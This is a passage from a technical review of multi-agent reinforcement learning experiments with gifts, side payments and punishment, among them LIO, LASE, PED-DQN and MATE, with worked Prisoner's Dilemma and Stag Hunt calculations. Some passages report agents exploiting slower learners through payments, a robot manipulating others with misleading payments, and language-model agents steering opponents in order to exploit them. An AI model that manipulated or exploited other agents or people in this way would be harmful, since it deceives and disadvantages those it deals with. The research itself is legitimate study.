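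Yet gifting died out under every regime. The budget groups' rates stayed slightly above zero only because agents that had used up their budget took the gifting action to stand still. Lupu and Precup explain the decline as a best response: an agent does better by accepting gifts and using its own time to collect apples, since even a free gift uses up a step.

All four groups eventually harvested sustainably. Their agents tagged each other until few enough were active for the apples to grow back, and every group settled on the same average number of untagged agents. Gifts therefore changed how quickly the groups reached this outcome but did not sustain it.

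### Incentive or side effect

Gifts helped only when giving reduced the giver's own reward. Lupu and Precup trace this to random exploration. Early in training, the agents chose nearly all their actions at random, so they often gave by accident. A zero-sum agent lost a point whenever it gave with another agent in range. It could avoid the loss by tagging whoever stood in front of it, so it learned to aim the tagging beam long before apples became scarce.

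The firing rates support this account. While the other groups collapsed, zero-sum agents mostly fired about a quarter as often as agents without gifts, yet they kept more of their rivals out of the game, so their shots must have hit more often. The other groups had to learn how to aim at the same time as they learned that tagging was useful.

Lupu and Precup argue that the gifts also worked as an incentive. To test this, they switched off tagging and gifting and ran copies of the agents saved at different points in training. All the groups eventually became greedy and exhausted the apples. But between episodes 1,500 and 3,000, the zero-sum agents declined more slowly and sometimes left isolated apples alone. Their gifting rate was steady in that period, so Lupu and Precup infer that the agents had been rewarding each other for restraint.

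This inference rests mostly on timing. Zero-sum agents had been training among accurate taggers, with fewer active rivals and more apples left on the map. Such an agent has less reason to grab the last apple before someone else does, so it might have learned restraint without being rewarded for it. The gifts also did not single out restrained agents, since the beam rewarded everyone in range, whether they had been greedy or not.

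The budget groups are further evidence against a strong incentive effect. Their gifts were worth as much to the recipients as zero-sum gifts, but these groups collapsed as badly as the one without gifts. The comparison is imperfect because the budgets also capped the number of gifts and gave agents less feedback about the beam's range. Still, most of the benefit looks like a side effect of training. An experiment could test this by deducting reward from agents when they use the gifting beam on others, but giving the recipients nothing. If the groups still didn't collapse, the gifts themselves would be unnecessary.

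The sample is also small. Each curve averages four sets of training settings, and the ten evaluation episodes for each set differ only in their starting positions.

### Gifts in the Stag Hunt

*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) studied gifts in coordination games, where agents do best by matching each other's choices. Its main example is the Stag Hunt, in which two agents each choose to hunt or forage. If both hunt, each gets 2. An agent that forages always gets 1. An agent that hunts alone gets −2, −6 or −10 in the low-, medium- and high-risk versions.

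Mutual hunting and mutual foraging are both Nash equilibria. Mutual hunting pays more, but it is risky if the partner is unreliable. When the partner hunts with probability y, hunting earns 2y + r(1 − y) on average, which beats foraging only if

y > (1 − r)/(2 − r).

The threshold is 75 per cent at low risk, 87.5 per cent at medium risk and about 92 per cent at high risk, so agents that start out unsure of each other tend to end up foraging.

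Wang and colleagues let each agent add a gift to its choice. The giver loses the full amount g, and with two agents the partner receives all of it. Both agents choose their move and their gift at the same moment, so an agent's payoff is

environment's payoff − own gift + partner's gift.

The partner's gift does not depend on what the agent does, so an agent always gets g more by making the same move without giving away g. Giving is therefore a strictly dominated action. Wang and colleagues use this to prove that gifts neither create nor remove equilibria in a one-shot game. The equilibria in which nobody randomises are the same as before, with all gifts equal to zero.

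Gifts can still change which equilibrium the agents reach. Wang and colleagues trained pairs of deep Q-learners with gifts of 10, repeating each experiment 1,024 times from random starting points. They measured how often the agents reached the equilibrium with the highest total reward:

| Game | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, high risk | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Stag Hunt, medium risk | 8.6% | 21.4% |
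| Stag Hunt, low risk | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Medium risk, three agents | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Medium risk, four agents | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Medium risk, ten repeated rounds | 0.0% | 19.7% |
| Assurance (a mismatch pays 0) | 56.8% | 63.3% |

Gifts helped most when hunting alone carried the largest penalty. At low risk they seemed to do slight harm, though the gap of 3.4 points could be chance with this many runs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra actions make exploration harder. Even with gifts, about four in five pairs did not end up hunting together.

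Exploration probably explains much of the pattern in the column without gifts. At first, the agents chose at random 30 per cent of the time, so a partner that preferred hunting still foraged in 15 per cent of rounds. That 85 per cent hunting rate was above the low-risk threshold, just below the medium-risk one and well below the high-risk one. If each agent is equally likely to prefer either move initially, both prefer hunting in a quarter of the runs, which is close to the low-risk result.

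### How an unconditional gift can help

Wang and colleagues describe gifts as a way of reducing the partner's risk, but a gift gives the recipient no more reason to hunt. At medium risk, a gift of 10 raises the payoff for hunting alone from −6 to 4, but it also raises the payoff for foraging from 1 to 11, so hunting alone is still 7 points worse.

The benefit must therefore come from how the agents learn. Besides running the Q-learning experiments, Wang and colleagues calculated which starting policies lead to mutual hunting when agents follow exact policy gradients. Gifts enlarged this set, called the basin of attraction, at every level of risk, and larger gifts generally enlarged it more.

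In this calculation, the gifts an agent receives do not affect its learning. A policy-gradient update compares each action's result with the agent's average result. The partner's gift raises both by the same amount, so it cancels out, but the reward the agent loses by giving does not.

For example, suppose the partner hunts 70 per cent of the time at medium risk. Hunting then earns −0.4 on average and foraging earns 1. An agent without gifts would shift towards foraging. Now let the agent hunt 60 per cent of the time and forage 20 per cent of the time without giving, and make each of these moves with a gift of 10 in another 10 per cent of rounds:

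| Action without a gift | Probability | Reward, leaving out gifts received | Gain over the average of −1.98 | Push on the action's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 0.6 | −0.4 | 1.58 | 0.95 |
| Forage | 0.2 | 1 | 2.98 | 0.60 |

The costly gifts lower the average reward, so both actions without gifts earn more than average. Foraging exceeds the average by more, but the push that learning gives an action is this gain multiplied by the action's probability, because an agent learns more about what it does often. Hunting earns less than foraging, but the agent does it more often, so it gets the larger push. The agent's total rate of hunting, with and without gifts, goes up.

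As the agent learns to stop giving, it strengthens whichever move it already favours. Agents that hunt more often than they forage, but are still below the threshold, would drift into foraging without gifts. With gifts, this strengthening takes some of them across the threshold. Most agents that favour foraging would have ended up foraging anyway. The basins that Wang and colleagues calculated would be the same if the agents threw their gifts away instead of passing them on.

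Received gifts may matter more to the Q-learners, which update the value of one action at a time. An agent that gets gifts while it is mostly hunting could mistakenly credit them to hunting until it has tried foraging often enough. This mistake would help by raising the agent's estimate of hunting's value. Wang and colleagues did not test Q-learners whose gifts went to nobody, so their results don't show how much the recipient's reward contributed. In a run that began with frequent gifts and ended in mutual hunting, the agents gave less and less as training went on.

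### Why the temptation to defect remains

Temporary gifts can be enough in the Stag Hunt because once both agents hunt reliably, neither gains by stopping. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent gains by defecting even when its partner cooperates, and gifts don't change this. With the standard payoffs, if a partner cooperates and gives 2, the agent gets 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting, the same gap of 1 as without the gift. Gifts might slow the drift towards defection, but the incentive to defect is still there when they fade.

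The balanced payments described earlier do change the incentive, because an agent receives them only if it cooperates. To have the same effect, a gift would have to come after the recipient's move and depend on it. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, made this possible by adding a step after the Prisoner's Dilemma in which agents could give each other reward. The agents learned by proximal policy optimization, a policy-gradient method. Groups that could give still did about as badly as groups that couldn't. By the time an agent can reward its partner for cooperating, it has already benefited from that cooperation, so giving would only reduce its own reward.

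Christoffersen and colleagues also overstate a proof by Wang and colleagues when they write that gifting cannot change the Nash equilibria of a game. The proof covers only one-shot games in which moves and gifts are simultaneous. In a repeated game, an agent can make its next move depend on whether it received a gift, and Wang and colleagues point out that this can create new equilibria. However, it is difficult to get independent learners to find them.

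So far, gifting has mostly failed to produce cooperation in these experiments. Phan and colleagues' gifting agents failed in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, as described earlier, possibly because giving took the place of a move. Kölle and colleagues removed that obstacle for their quantum Q-learners by making the gift a separate yes-or-no decision in each round. Even so, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that paid for their gifts quickly stopped giving. Agents with a free budget of 10 gifts per episode gave more often and cooperated briefly at times, but still did poorly overall.

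The same study included a low-risk Stag Hunt, where agents with zero-sum gifts did not learn to hunt in response to the other agent's hunting. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues, who found no benefit from gifts at low risk. In Chicken, one agent still exploited the other almost completely when zero-sum gifts were available.

Some researchers keep agents giving by setting the payments outside the learned policy. In *LASE*, the method from *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), each agent divides its reward among itself and the others according to an estimate of its social relationship with each of them. The payments are zero-sum, so giving lowers the giver's own reward, but an agent cannot learn to stop giving for that reason alone.

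Agents' goals also affect how much they give. In *The Energy Society* (2026), a simulation in which agents can donate energy but shut down if they spend too much, agents made almost no donations when they competed. They donated much more often when they shared a goal, and some gave so much that they shut down. Those donors were serving the group's objective, so their donations are not evidence about self-interested agents.

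### When giving brings something back

Independent learners can learn to give if giving reliably brings a return. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, using a game in which three players each start with five chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player either gives one of these chips to another player or discards it. The player with the most chips at the end wins 1 point, and players who tie for first place share the point.

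Two players who exchange chips can beat the third and get half a point each. But a player who receives a chip does even better by giving nothing back. When Hughes and colleagues trained three independent learners, giving fell to zero and all three tied, with a third of a point each. The researchers then replaced one learner with a program that copied another learner's actions. That learner learned to give to the program, and the two shared the win.

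Both experiments used the same learning algorithm, so the learners were able to discover the value of giving but lacked a partner who reciprocated. Hughes and colleagues conclude that independent learners can adapt to existing reciprocity but cannot create it. Giving a chip transfers an item in the game, not reward directly, but a giver in Harvest faces the same problem.

Lupu and Precup draw a similar conclusion from biology. They note that for reciprocal altruism to evolve, organisms must have many opportunities to help each other and must be able to identify cheats. Agents in Harvest have many such opportunities, but they all look alike, so an agent cannot favour those that have been generous. Giving each agent a visible identity would help, but agents would then have to learn how to treat every other agent separately, which becomes harder as the group grows.

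Larger gains from giving might also make it worth the risk. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test games for groups of agents, includes one in which a token gains value each time an agent gives it away, up to two times. Giving therefore creates wealth, but the giver still has to trust the recipient to return some of it.

### Gifts that the recipient cannot see

Reciprocity is even harder when recipients don't know they have received anything. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) studies this problem in a small grid world. Two agents each have a locked door, but there is only one key. Each agent gets a reward for opening its own door, and both get a larger reward if they open both doors within 150 steps. To earn the larger reward, the first agent to use the key has to drop it for the other.

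The gift in this task is the key itself, and no reward passes between the agents. An agent that finds the key cannot tell whether its partner has already used it and left it there. Once an agent has opened its own door, it loses nothing by giving up the key, so the agents have no conflict of interest. Any failure must therefore come from difficulty in learning rather than a temptation to defect, which makes the task a useful comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma.

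Malenfant and Richards tested a range of algorithms, including several designed for cooperative groups, and all of them opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. Many learned to drop the key less often than chance. Dropping the key benefits an agent only if its partner can already find and use it, which is rare early in training. Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open did not solve the problem.

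Plain policy-gradient agents succeeded much more often than random agents once each agent was told its own last action, though their results varied widely. With this information and a memory, an agent could connect the shared reward with having dropped the key earlier. The other algorithms still failed.

Malenfant and Richards made the successful agents more consistent by adding a correction to their updates, meant to account for how the shared reward depends on a partner that is also learning. The most stable version uses the agent's own policy in place of its partner's, which is reasonable here because both have the same task. Two versions of LOLA, which uses the partner's actual policy, reached similar typical success rates but were less stable. The correction requires agents to know which part of their reward is shared, and a Prisoner's Dilemma has no shared reward.

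## Experiments in which agents learn what to pay each other

Yang and colleagues argue in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* that ordinary learners are bad at paying each other because a payment takes time to change the recipient's behaviour. Reinforcement learning judges an action by the rewards that follow it within the same episode, but the recipient usually needs many updates, spread over many episodes, before it behaves differently. The giver therefore learns from the cost of its payment but not from the later benefit.

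Ordinary learners can sometimes learn to pay each other despite the delay. In an experiment in *History Matters* (2026), two independent Q-learners took turns as the active agent and could help each other. Without payments, both had learned to refuse to help after 5,000 episodes. When they could also transfer money, agent B learned to pay agent A one unit on A's turns, and both agents helped on all ten of their turns. The game was very small, with two agents and two alternating states.

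### How LIO works

LIO, short for Learning to Incentivize Others, deals with the delay by making the giver calculate how its payments will change the recipient's policy. Each agent has an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function that sets its payments to the others. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode, making payments as they go.
2. Each agent updates its policy by policy gradient, using its environment reward plus the payments it received.
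3. The agents play a second episode with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to raise its own environment reward in the second episode, minus a charge for what it paid in the first.

In symbols, the incentive function's parameters η move in the direction that increases

J(θ̂) − α · L(η)

where θ̂ is the recipient's policy after its update, J is the giver's environment reward in the second episode, L is the total that the giver paid in the first, and α is the weight on this cost. The payments affect J only through the recipient's update, so the chain rule gives

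dJ/dη = (dθ̂/dη) · (dJ/dθ̂).

The first factor is how much the recipient's update would have changed if the payments had been slightly different. The giver can calculate this because the payments are part of the return in the recipient's policy-gradient formula. The second factor is how much a change in the recipient's policy affects the giver's environment reward, which the giver estimates from the second episode. If there are several recipients, the giver multiplies the two factors for each one and adds up the results.

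In the basic version, the giver knows the recipient's policy parameters and how they change. Yang and colleagues also built a decentralised version, in which the giver estimates the recipient's policy from its actions and simulates the update. Even then, the giver needs to know or estimate the recipient's observations and rewards.

### One update in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose agent 1 pays agent 2 an amount p for cooperating and d for defecting. With the standard payoffs, agent 2 gains 1 by defecting, so its update changes its probability of cooperating, y, by

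δ(p − d − 1)

where δ is the step size. Agent 1's environment reward per round rises by 2 for each unit of y. An extra point in p is therefore worth 2δ to agent 1, and an extra point in d is worth −2δ.

Let δ = 0.1, y = 0.5, p = 0.9 and d = 0.2, with the charge for paying left out. Agent 2's update is 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.2 − 1) = −0.03, so it now cooperates 47 per cent of the time. If Agent 1's step size is 1, it then raises p by 0.2 to 1.1 and lowers d by 0.2 to 0. Agent 2's next update is 0.1 × (1.1 − 0 − 1) = +0.01, so it cooperates more, because the difference between the two payments now exceeds 1, the minimum balanced payment derived earlier.

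Yang and colleagues use these equations to prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation, but their proof leaves out the charge for paying. Without that charge, the push on p is 2δ no matter how much agent 2 already cooperates, so the payment keeps growing until it reaches a limit set by the designer.

Charging agent 1 for its payments can reverse the result. When agent 2 cooperates half the time, raising the payment p by one point costs agent 1 half a point per round. The increase raises agent 2's cooperation rate by 0.1 at the next update, which is worth only 0.2 points per round to agent 1. If agent 1 counted the full cost, it would reduce the payment.

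That would be short-sighted, because agent 2's extra cooperation lasts beyond the next episode. After three episodes, the gain would be 0.6, enough to justify the payment. LIO calculates the effect of payments only one update ahead. Yang and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest that the giver could calculate the effect over a series of updates.

### Who bears the cost in LIO

In LIO, the cost of a payment counts against the incentive function, which decides on payments, and not against the policy. Yang and colleagues argue that training would otherwise penalise the policy for payments it did not decide on.

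In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, leaving an agent's payments out of its policy's reward makes no difference to the policy. The payment depends on the partner's action, so deducting it would lower the reward for cooperating and for defecting by the same amount. In longer games, an agent's moves can affect what its partner does next, and so how much the agent will owe. LIO's policy ignores this effect.

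The weight α matters more. Yang and colleagues found that training was sensitive to it. If it is too high, payments fall to zero before anyone has learned what they do, and if it is zero, agents may pay for nothing useful. They used different settings in each game:

| Game | Runs | Largest payment | Weight on the cost | Result for LIO agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 20 | 3 | 0 | Joint reward near −2, the value of mutual cooperation |
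| Escape Room, two agents | 20 | 2 | 1, at a tenth of the learning rate | Near the optimum of 9 |
| Escape Room, three agents | 20 | 2 | 1, at a tenth of the learning rate | Near the optimum of 8 |
| Cleanup, two agents | 5 | 2 | 0.0001 | Close to agents trained centrally on their joint reward |

Paying was therefore free in the Prisoner's Dilemma and almost free in Cleanup, where an agent counted a payment of 1 point as a loss of 0.0001. LIO agents, unlike MATE agents, do choose their payments in their own interest, but these two experiments do not show that they would pay if payments counted in full as losses. Escape Room is better evidence because payments did count in full there, although the agents learned more slowly from this cost than from the benefits.

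### Results in Escape Room and Cleanup

In Escape Room, policy-gradient agents without payments never found a cooperative solution. They either stayed where they were or all went to the door. With LIO, one agent left through the door while the others pulled the lever. By the end of training, agents still received payments for pulling the lever, but the agent at the door received almost nothing. The decentralised version also solved both games, but more slowly.

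Yang and colleagues also let policy-gradient agents and LOLA agents send reward as an ordinary action. Both kinds sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely between runs. Yang and colleagues see this as strong evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning is poorly suited to learning payments. The comparison is not quite even, since the policy-gradient agents lost the full amount they gave, while LIO reduced this cost. A fairer test would make giving reward equally costly for policy-gradient and LIO agents.

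The Cleanup experiments used two agents on maps of 7×7 and 10×10 squares. One LIO agent learned to clean the river while the other collected almost all the apples and paid the cleaner. Ordinary learners also learned to clean, but then competed for the apples.

Yang and colleagues tested what the apple collector was paying for by pairing it with three scripted partners during training. One cleaned waste, one fired the cleaning beam but missed, and one walked around in the river. At several points up to episode 35,000, the collector paid much more for successful cleaning than for misses. After episode 40,000, it also paid for misses. Its real partner hardly ever missed by then, so the collector probably had too few examples of misses to tell the two apart. An agent can therefore forget what to pay for once everyone behaves well, and a partner that only pretends to clean could then exploit it.

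### Paying while defecting

Two LIO agents cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma because each pays the other. When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary policy-gradient learner, the ordinary learner cooperated and the LIO agent defected, and their joint reward was near −3. The ordinary learner could not pay, so the LIO agent had no reason to cooperate.

This is the same outcome as in the equilibrium that Kolumbus and colleagues found, where one user's agent pays and defects. Whether it counts as exploitation depends on the payment. The table shows what each agent would get if the payer bore the whole cost:

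| Outcome | Payer | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Both defect, no payment | −2 | −2 |
| Payer defects, pays 0.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Payer defects, pays 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Payer defects, pays 3 | −3 | 0 |

If the payment is between 1 and 2, both agents do better than under mutual defection. This is a trade, though the pair still earns 1 point less from the environment than it would by mutual cooperation. If the payment is below 1, the recipient would do better to defect, so the payer is exploiting it.

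The recipient probably did well in the experiment. The weight on the cost was zero in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so nothing pushed the payment down, and it could rise as high as 3. If it reached 3, both the recipient and the payer would finish with about 0, and the simulator would have supplied the 3 points.

A recipient loses out more clearly in a version of Escape Room where only agent A1 can leave through the door and only agent A2 can pull the lever. Pulling the lever lowers A2's reward by 1, while doing nothing gives it 0. A LIO agent in the role of A1 quickly learned to pay an ordinary learner in the role of A2, and their combined reward came close to the maximum of 9. But A2's average reward, including payments, was below zero, so it would have been better off never pulling the lever.

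Yang and colleagues explain that A1 does not have to keep paying more than 1. Once A2 regularly pulls the lever, it explores less and less, so it may not discover that doing nothing has become the better choice. A1 benefits from A2's slowness to learn. A rational player would stop pulling the lever as soon as the payment fell below 1, and the theory of side payments described earlier relies on this.

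Yang and colleagues leave open how to prevent an agent from using its incentive function to exploit others, and agents in their setup cannot refuse a payment. *PIMbot* (2023) describes how a robot with a LIO-style incentive function could manipulate other robots by combining misleading payments with harmful actions. An agent can also exploit a learner without paying it. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), language-model agents learned to use their moves in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to steer other learners. The shaping agent needed a longer period of cooperation before it could exploit opponents that were initially inclined to defect.

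### Making the payer bear the full cost

*On Learning Stable Cooperation in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Paid Incentives* (Sun, Pieroth et al., 2022) criticises LIO for letting agents create reward when they pay. It analyses a version in which each payment comes out of the payer's own reward, and proves the conditions under which two such agents will learn to cooperate.

The agents update their policies and payments much as in the worked example, but with the full cost included. Payments for defection always fall to zero. With the standard payoffs, the payment for cooperation then changes in proportion to

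2δ − y

where 2δ is the benefit of the partner's next update and y is the cost, since the agent pays only when its partner cooperates. When the partner always cooperates, y is 1, so the payment holds up only if δ is at least one half. In general, Sun and colleagues prove that agents with identical starting points sustain mutual cooperation if δ(R − S) ≥ 1, and that their cooperation does not converge to 100 per cent otherwise.

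In the simulations, δ is the learning rate multiplied by 100, because each update accounts for the discounted rewards from all future rounds. The threshold is therefore a learning rate of 0.005. The agents quickly reached stable cooperation with a rate of 0.006, but with 0.004 their cooperation and payments rose and fell in cycles.

The formula explains the cycles. At a rate of 0.004, δ is 0.4 and 2δ is 0.8. While the partner cooperates less than 80 per cent of the time, the agent raises its payment, and once the payment exceeds 1, the partner cooperates more. When cooperation passes 80 per cent, the agent lowers its payment to save tokens. The payment eventually drops below 1, cooperation falls, and the cycle begins again.

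A δ of one half means that one extra point of payment raises the partner's probability of cooperating by 50 percentage points in a single update. Few practical learners change that fast. The threshold is so high mainly because the payer, like a LIO agent, counts only the effect of the next update. A payer that looked further ahead would have a reason to keep paying a slower learner, so the result applies to this way of learning payments, not to self-interested payment in general.

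The size of the payments also shows that these agents do not calculate the best payment exactly. At the threshold, each ended up paying 2.5, and above it they paid the maximum of 3, although a partner's cooperation is worth only 2 to an agent that cooperates. In the update formula, extra payments still count as increasing cooperation when the partner already cooperates every time. An agent that recognised that these extra payments had no effect would cut its payment to about 1, just enough to keep its partner cooperating. The overpayment does no harm here because both agents pay the same amount and the payments cancel, but it would matter if only one paid.

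The proof also requires both agents to start with the same policy and the same payments. In one simulation with different starting payments and a learning rate too low to meet the condition, cooperation settled below 100 per cent. Sun and colleagues leave the conditions for such partial cooperation to future work.

### Payments based on the effect of an action

LIO has to learn a whole incentive function, which takes time. Two other methods calculate each payment from the effect of the recipient's action on the payer.

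The first method, PED-DQN, comes from *Inducing Cooperation through Reward Reshaping based on Peer Evaluations* (Hostallero, Kim and colleagues, 2020). Each agent has two networks that estimate the value of actions. One learns from the environment's rewards alone, and the agent uses it to measure how much better or worse a step turned out than expected, as MATE's temporal-difference test does. The agent sends this figure to its peers. Each peer averages the figures it receives, multiplies the average by a weight β and adds the result to its own reward. Its other network learns from this sum and chooses its actions.

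In a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, ordinary Q-learners learned to defect. With peer evaluations, they learned to cooperate, and the shaped rewards at the end of training were as follows:

| Outcome | Environment's reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3.11 |
| Only the agent cooperates | 0 | 0.10 |
| Only the agent defects | 4 | 1.11 |
| Both defect | 1 | −1.90 |

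The evaluation an agent receives is 3 points lower when it defects than when it cooperates, which matches the 3 points its partner loses. Defecting still gains the agent 1 point from the environment, so it now leaves the agent 2 points worse off overall. The partner's expectations do not affect this difference, because they lower the partner's evaluations of cooperation and defection equally. PED-DQN therefore avoids the problem that rising expectations cause in MATE.

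With a weight of 1, adding the partner's evaluation has almost the same effect on learning as adding the partner's reward. The agents in effect learn from the pair's total reward, so their cooperation is unsurprising. The sender also gives up no reward when it makes the payment. Hostallero and colleagues say that they assume some willingness to cooperate. They describe β as a measure of that willingness and note that a positive β can stop an agent from reaching its own best result. At β = 0, the agents are ordinary independent learners. PED-DQN therefore trains agents that already accept some responsibility for each other, and it does not explain why a selfish agent would accept the evaluations.

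In the second method, LASE, from *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, agents give away shares of their own rewards. To set another agent's share, a LASE agent estimates its own future reward given what that agent has just done. It subtracts the average of its estimates for all the actions the other agent might have taken, weighted by how likely it thought each one was, and divides the difference by the range of possible values. If the result is negative, it gives the other agent nothing.

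In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means that an agent that expected its partner to cooperate with probability q gives away a share 1 − q of its reward if the partner cooperates, and nothing if the partner defects. The less the agent expected cooperation, the larger the share it gives away when the partner cooperates.

Gifts therefore shrink as cooperation becomes normal. The experiment used payoffs of T = 1.2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.2. If both agents cooperate with probability y and predict each other correctly, cooperating in a single round earns 1 − 1.2y more than defecting, after gifts. This advantage disappears when y reaches about 83 per cent. The trained agents, which also remembered the previous round, settled at around 93 per cent.

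The rule also depends on rewards being positive. With the standard payoffs, mutual cooperation gives each agent −1, and a share of −1 is a penalty, so a LASE agent would punish its partner for cooperating. Adding a constant to all the payoffs would solve this, but someone has to know to do it.

Kong, Huang and colleagues, who developed LASE, compared it with LIO and other methods in four games, including the Coin Game and a four-agent version of Cleanup, with five runs each. LASE earned a higher total than LIO in every game. In Cleanup, one LASE agent did all the cleaning and earned nothing from the environment, but received the most gifts. On a scale where 1 is perfect equality, the LASE group scored 0.80 after gifts, compared with 0.50 for agents trained on the group's total reward. LASE agents also gave more to a scripted partner that always cleaned than to one that only picked apples.

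### Leaving others to pay

When Kong and colleagues put one LASE agent into a Cleanup group with three ordinary learners, it paid one of them to clean the river. The other two benefited from the payments, collecting apples without cleaning or paying. The group did far better than a group of four ordinary learners, which earned almost nothing.

Everyone gains if somebody pays for cooperation, but each agent would prefer somebody else to do it. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021) call this a second-order social dilemma in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*. LIO's original experiments mostly avoided the problem. In Cleanup with two agents and in Escape Room with two or three, only one agent ends up with a reason to pay, so it can't rely on another to do it. The exception is a five-agent Escape Room in which three agents pull the lever and two can leave, and LIO agents reached the optimum there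 too.

Dong and colleagues studied the problem in a game with ten agents. An agent can pay 1 point to add 3 points to a pool that all participants share equally, or it can defect by taking its share without contributing. It can also stay out and get a fixed reward of 1 point. Some agents contribute and also punish defectors, paying 0.35 points per defector to deduct 2 points from each.

Punishers and plain contributors get the same benefits, but only punishers pay for the punishment. If each of the other nine agents defects with probability 0.2, a punisher pays on average 9 × 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.63 more per round than a plain contributor. Policy-gradient learners therefore shift from punishing to only contributing. When too few punishers remain, defecting becomes profitable again and cooperation collapses. Dong and colleagues found no starting mix that led the population to settle on cooperation.

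When punishers also fined contributors who did not punish, however, populations that started with enough punishers stayed cooperative. This only works if agents can tell who has failed to punish, and somebody has to enforce these extra fines as well.

Dong and colleagues propose a different remedy, based on the human tendency to associate with similar people. They add a term to the training objective that pushes agents that behave similarly in the game to make similar payments. If most of the apple pickers pay the cleaners, the rest learn to pay them too.

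The experiments used Cleanup and Harvest, with up to ten agents and five runs per method. In Cleanup, only some apple pickers rewarded cleaners at first, and the group's total reward rose and fell. Later, nearly all of them did. In the final stage, three agents collected apples and rewarded the two that cleaned. Without the added term, the method did worse than every alternative in Cleanup with five and ten agents. With three agents, LIO learned to cooperate quickly, but it was less effective in larger groups.

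These payments were also subsidised, since giving a reward of 1 cost the giver 0.1. Dong and colleagues chose this price because agents stopped paying when it was too high and paid too freely when it was too low. They also had to leave received payments out of the training of the incentive function, because agents otherwise learned to exchange rewards constantly whatever anyone was doing, much as MATE agents with large tokens did in Harvest. The added term is not self-interested, since an agent that cared only about its own reward would rather let the others pay.

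Evolutionary models, in which successful strategies spread through a population, contain the same obstacle. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) separates what a payer spends from the effect on the recipient. In its model of the Prisoner's Dilemma, how far cooperators who reward or punish fall behind other cooperators depends only on what they spend. A reward still raises the group's total payoff if the recipient gains more than the payer spends, while a punishment always lowers it because both sides lose.

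In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) tried to limit how much reward agents lose by punishing others. In their method, APC, each agent trains a network to predict which actions by others would hurt it most, then punishes those actions in proportion to their harm. If defections do not become rarer, the agent punishes less often, so that it does not keep losing reward by punishing an agent that does not respond.

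In these experiments, punishing another agent also lowers the punisher's own reward. In the Coin Game, a full punishment took 1.1 points from each of the two agents, slightly more than the 1 point an agent gains from a coin. APC agents learned to leave each other's coins alone faster than any alternative, and did well in three larger games, with five runs per method. Agents with punishment as an ordinary action mostly failed to learn when to use it. Tang and colleagues also tested a method that rewards agents for punishing, and its Coin Game agents learned to punish everything and collected hardly any coins.

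However, APC does not remove the second-order dilemma, because its agents punish by rule rather than by choice. The policy learns from a reward that includes the cost of punishing, but it controls only the agent's moves in the game. In Tang and colleagues' proof that APC leads to cooperation, the expected cost of punishing is the same whether an agent contributes or defects, so it cancels out. An agent that could stop punishing while the others continued would avoid that cost.

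## Payments that agents can evade and payments that are enforced

MATE and DRIVE agents follow a built-in payment rule, but agents from different designers could break it. An agent might keep the tokens it receives and send none, or misreport its rewards. A payment scheme for self-interested agents therefore has to work despite some cheating, or somebody has to enforce it.

### When one agent breaks the MATE protocol

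Phan and colleagues trained MATE groups in which one agent deviated from the protocol. In one version, the agent skipped the exchange and learned from the environment's reward alone. In another, it sent no tokens but still received and answered other agents' tokens. In the third, it sent tokens but ignored the replies.

Each deviation protects the agent from rejections, which are the only penalty in MATE. The table shows the shaped reward of agent A in one step of the four-agent Coin Game, with a token of 1 and all agents expecting zero:

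| What A does about tokens | A takes C's coin | A leaves it for C | A collects its own coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the protocol | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Skips the exchange | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sends no tokens, or ignores replies | 2 | 1 | 2 |

An agent that follows the protocol gains 1 by leaving C's coin alone, but under every deviation it gains 1 by taking the coin, as a naive learner does.

Whether A would want to deviate depends on how much it values tokens. If it values a token as much as a point, A earns more by following the protocol, because it also collects the positive replies. If it values only the environment's points, A does best to ignore the tokens and take every coin. MATE's subsidy therefore makes honesty look attractive, and honesty could stop looking attractive if the senders had to fund the tokens.

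In the four-agent Coin Game, all three deviations made the group less efficient than a full MATE group, though it still did better than naive learners. Skipping the exchange hurt the group most. Compared with LIO agents, the group whose deviator ignored replies was slightly more efficient, while the group whose deviator sent no tokens was less efficient but had a higher own-coin rate.

Phan and colleagues explain this ranking by the features of tit-for-tat that each deviator lacks. Judging by the payoffs, skipping may be worst for a more specific reason, which is that an agent that skips the exchange cannot reject anyone's token, so the honest agents can take its coins without a penalty. If A skips and B takes A's coin, C and D still accept B's token and B gets 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, compared with 2 for leaving the coin. C and D have the same incentive to defect against A.

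In Harvest with twelve agents, none of the deviations reduced cooperation. Phan and colleagues attribute the difference from the Coin Game to the range of communication. Every agent in the Coin Game exchanges tokens with every other, so when a deviator takes another agent's coin, that agent rejects the tokens of all the honest bystanders. In Harvest, agents exchange tokens only with those they can see, so a deviation disrupts only nearby exchanges.

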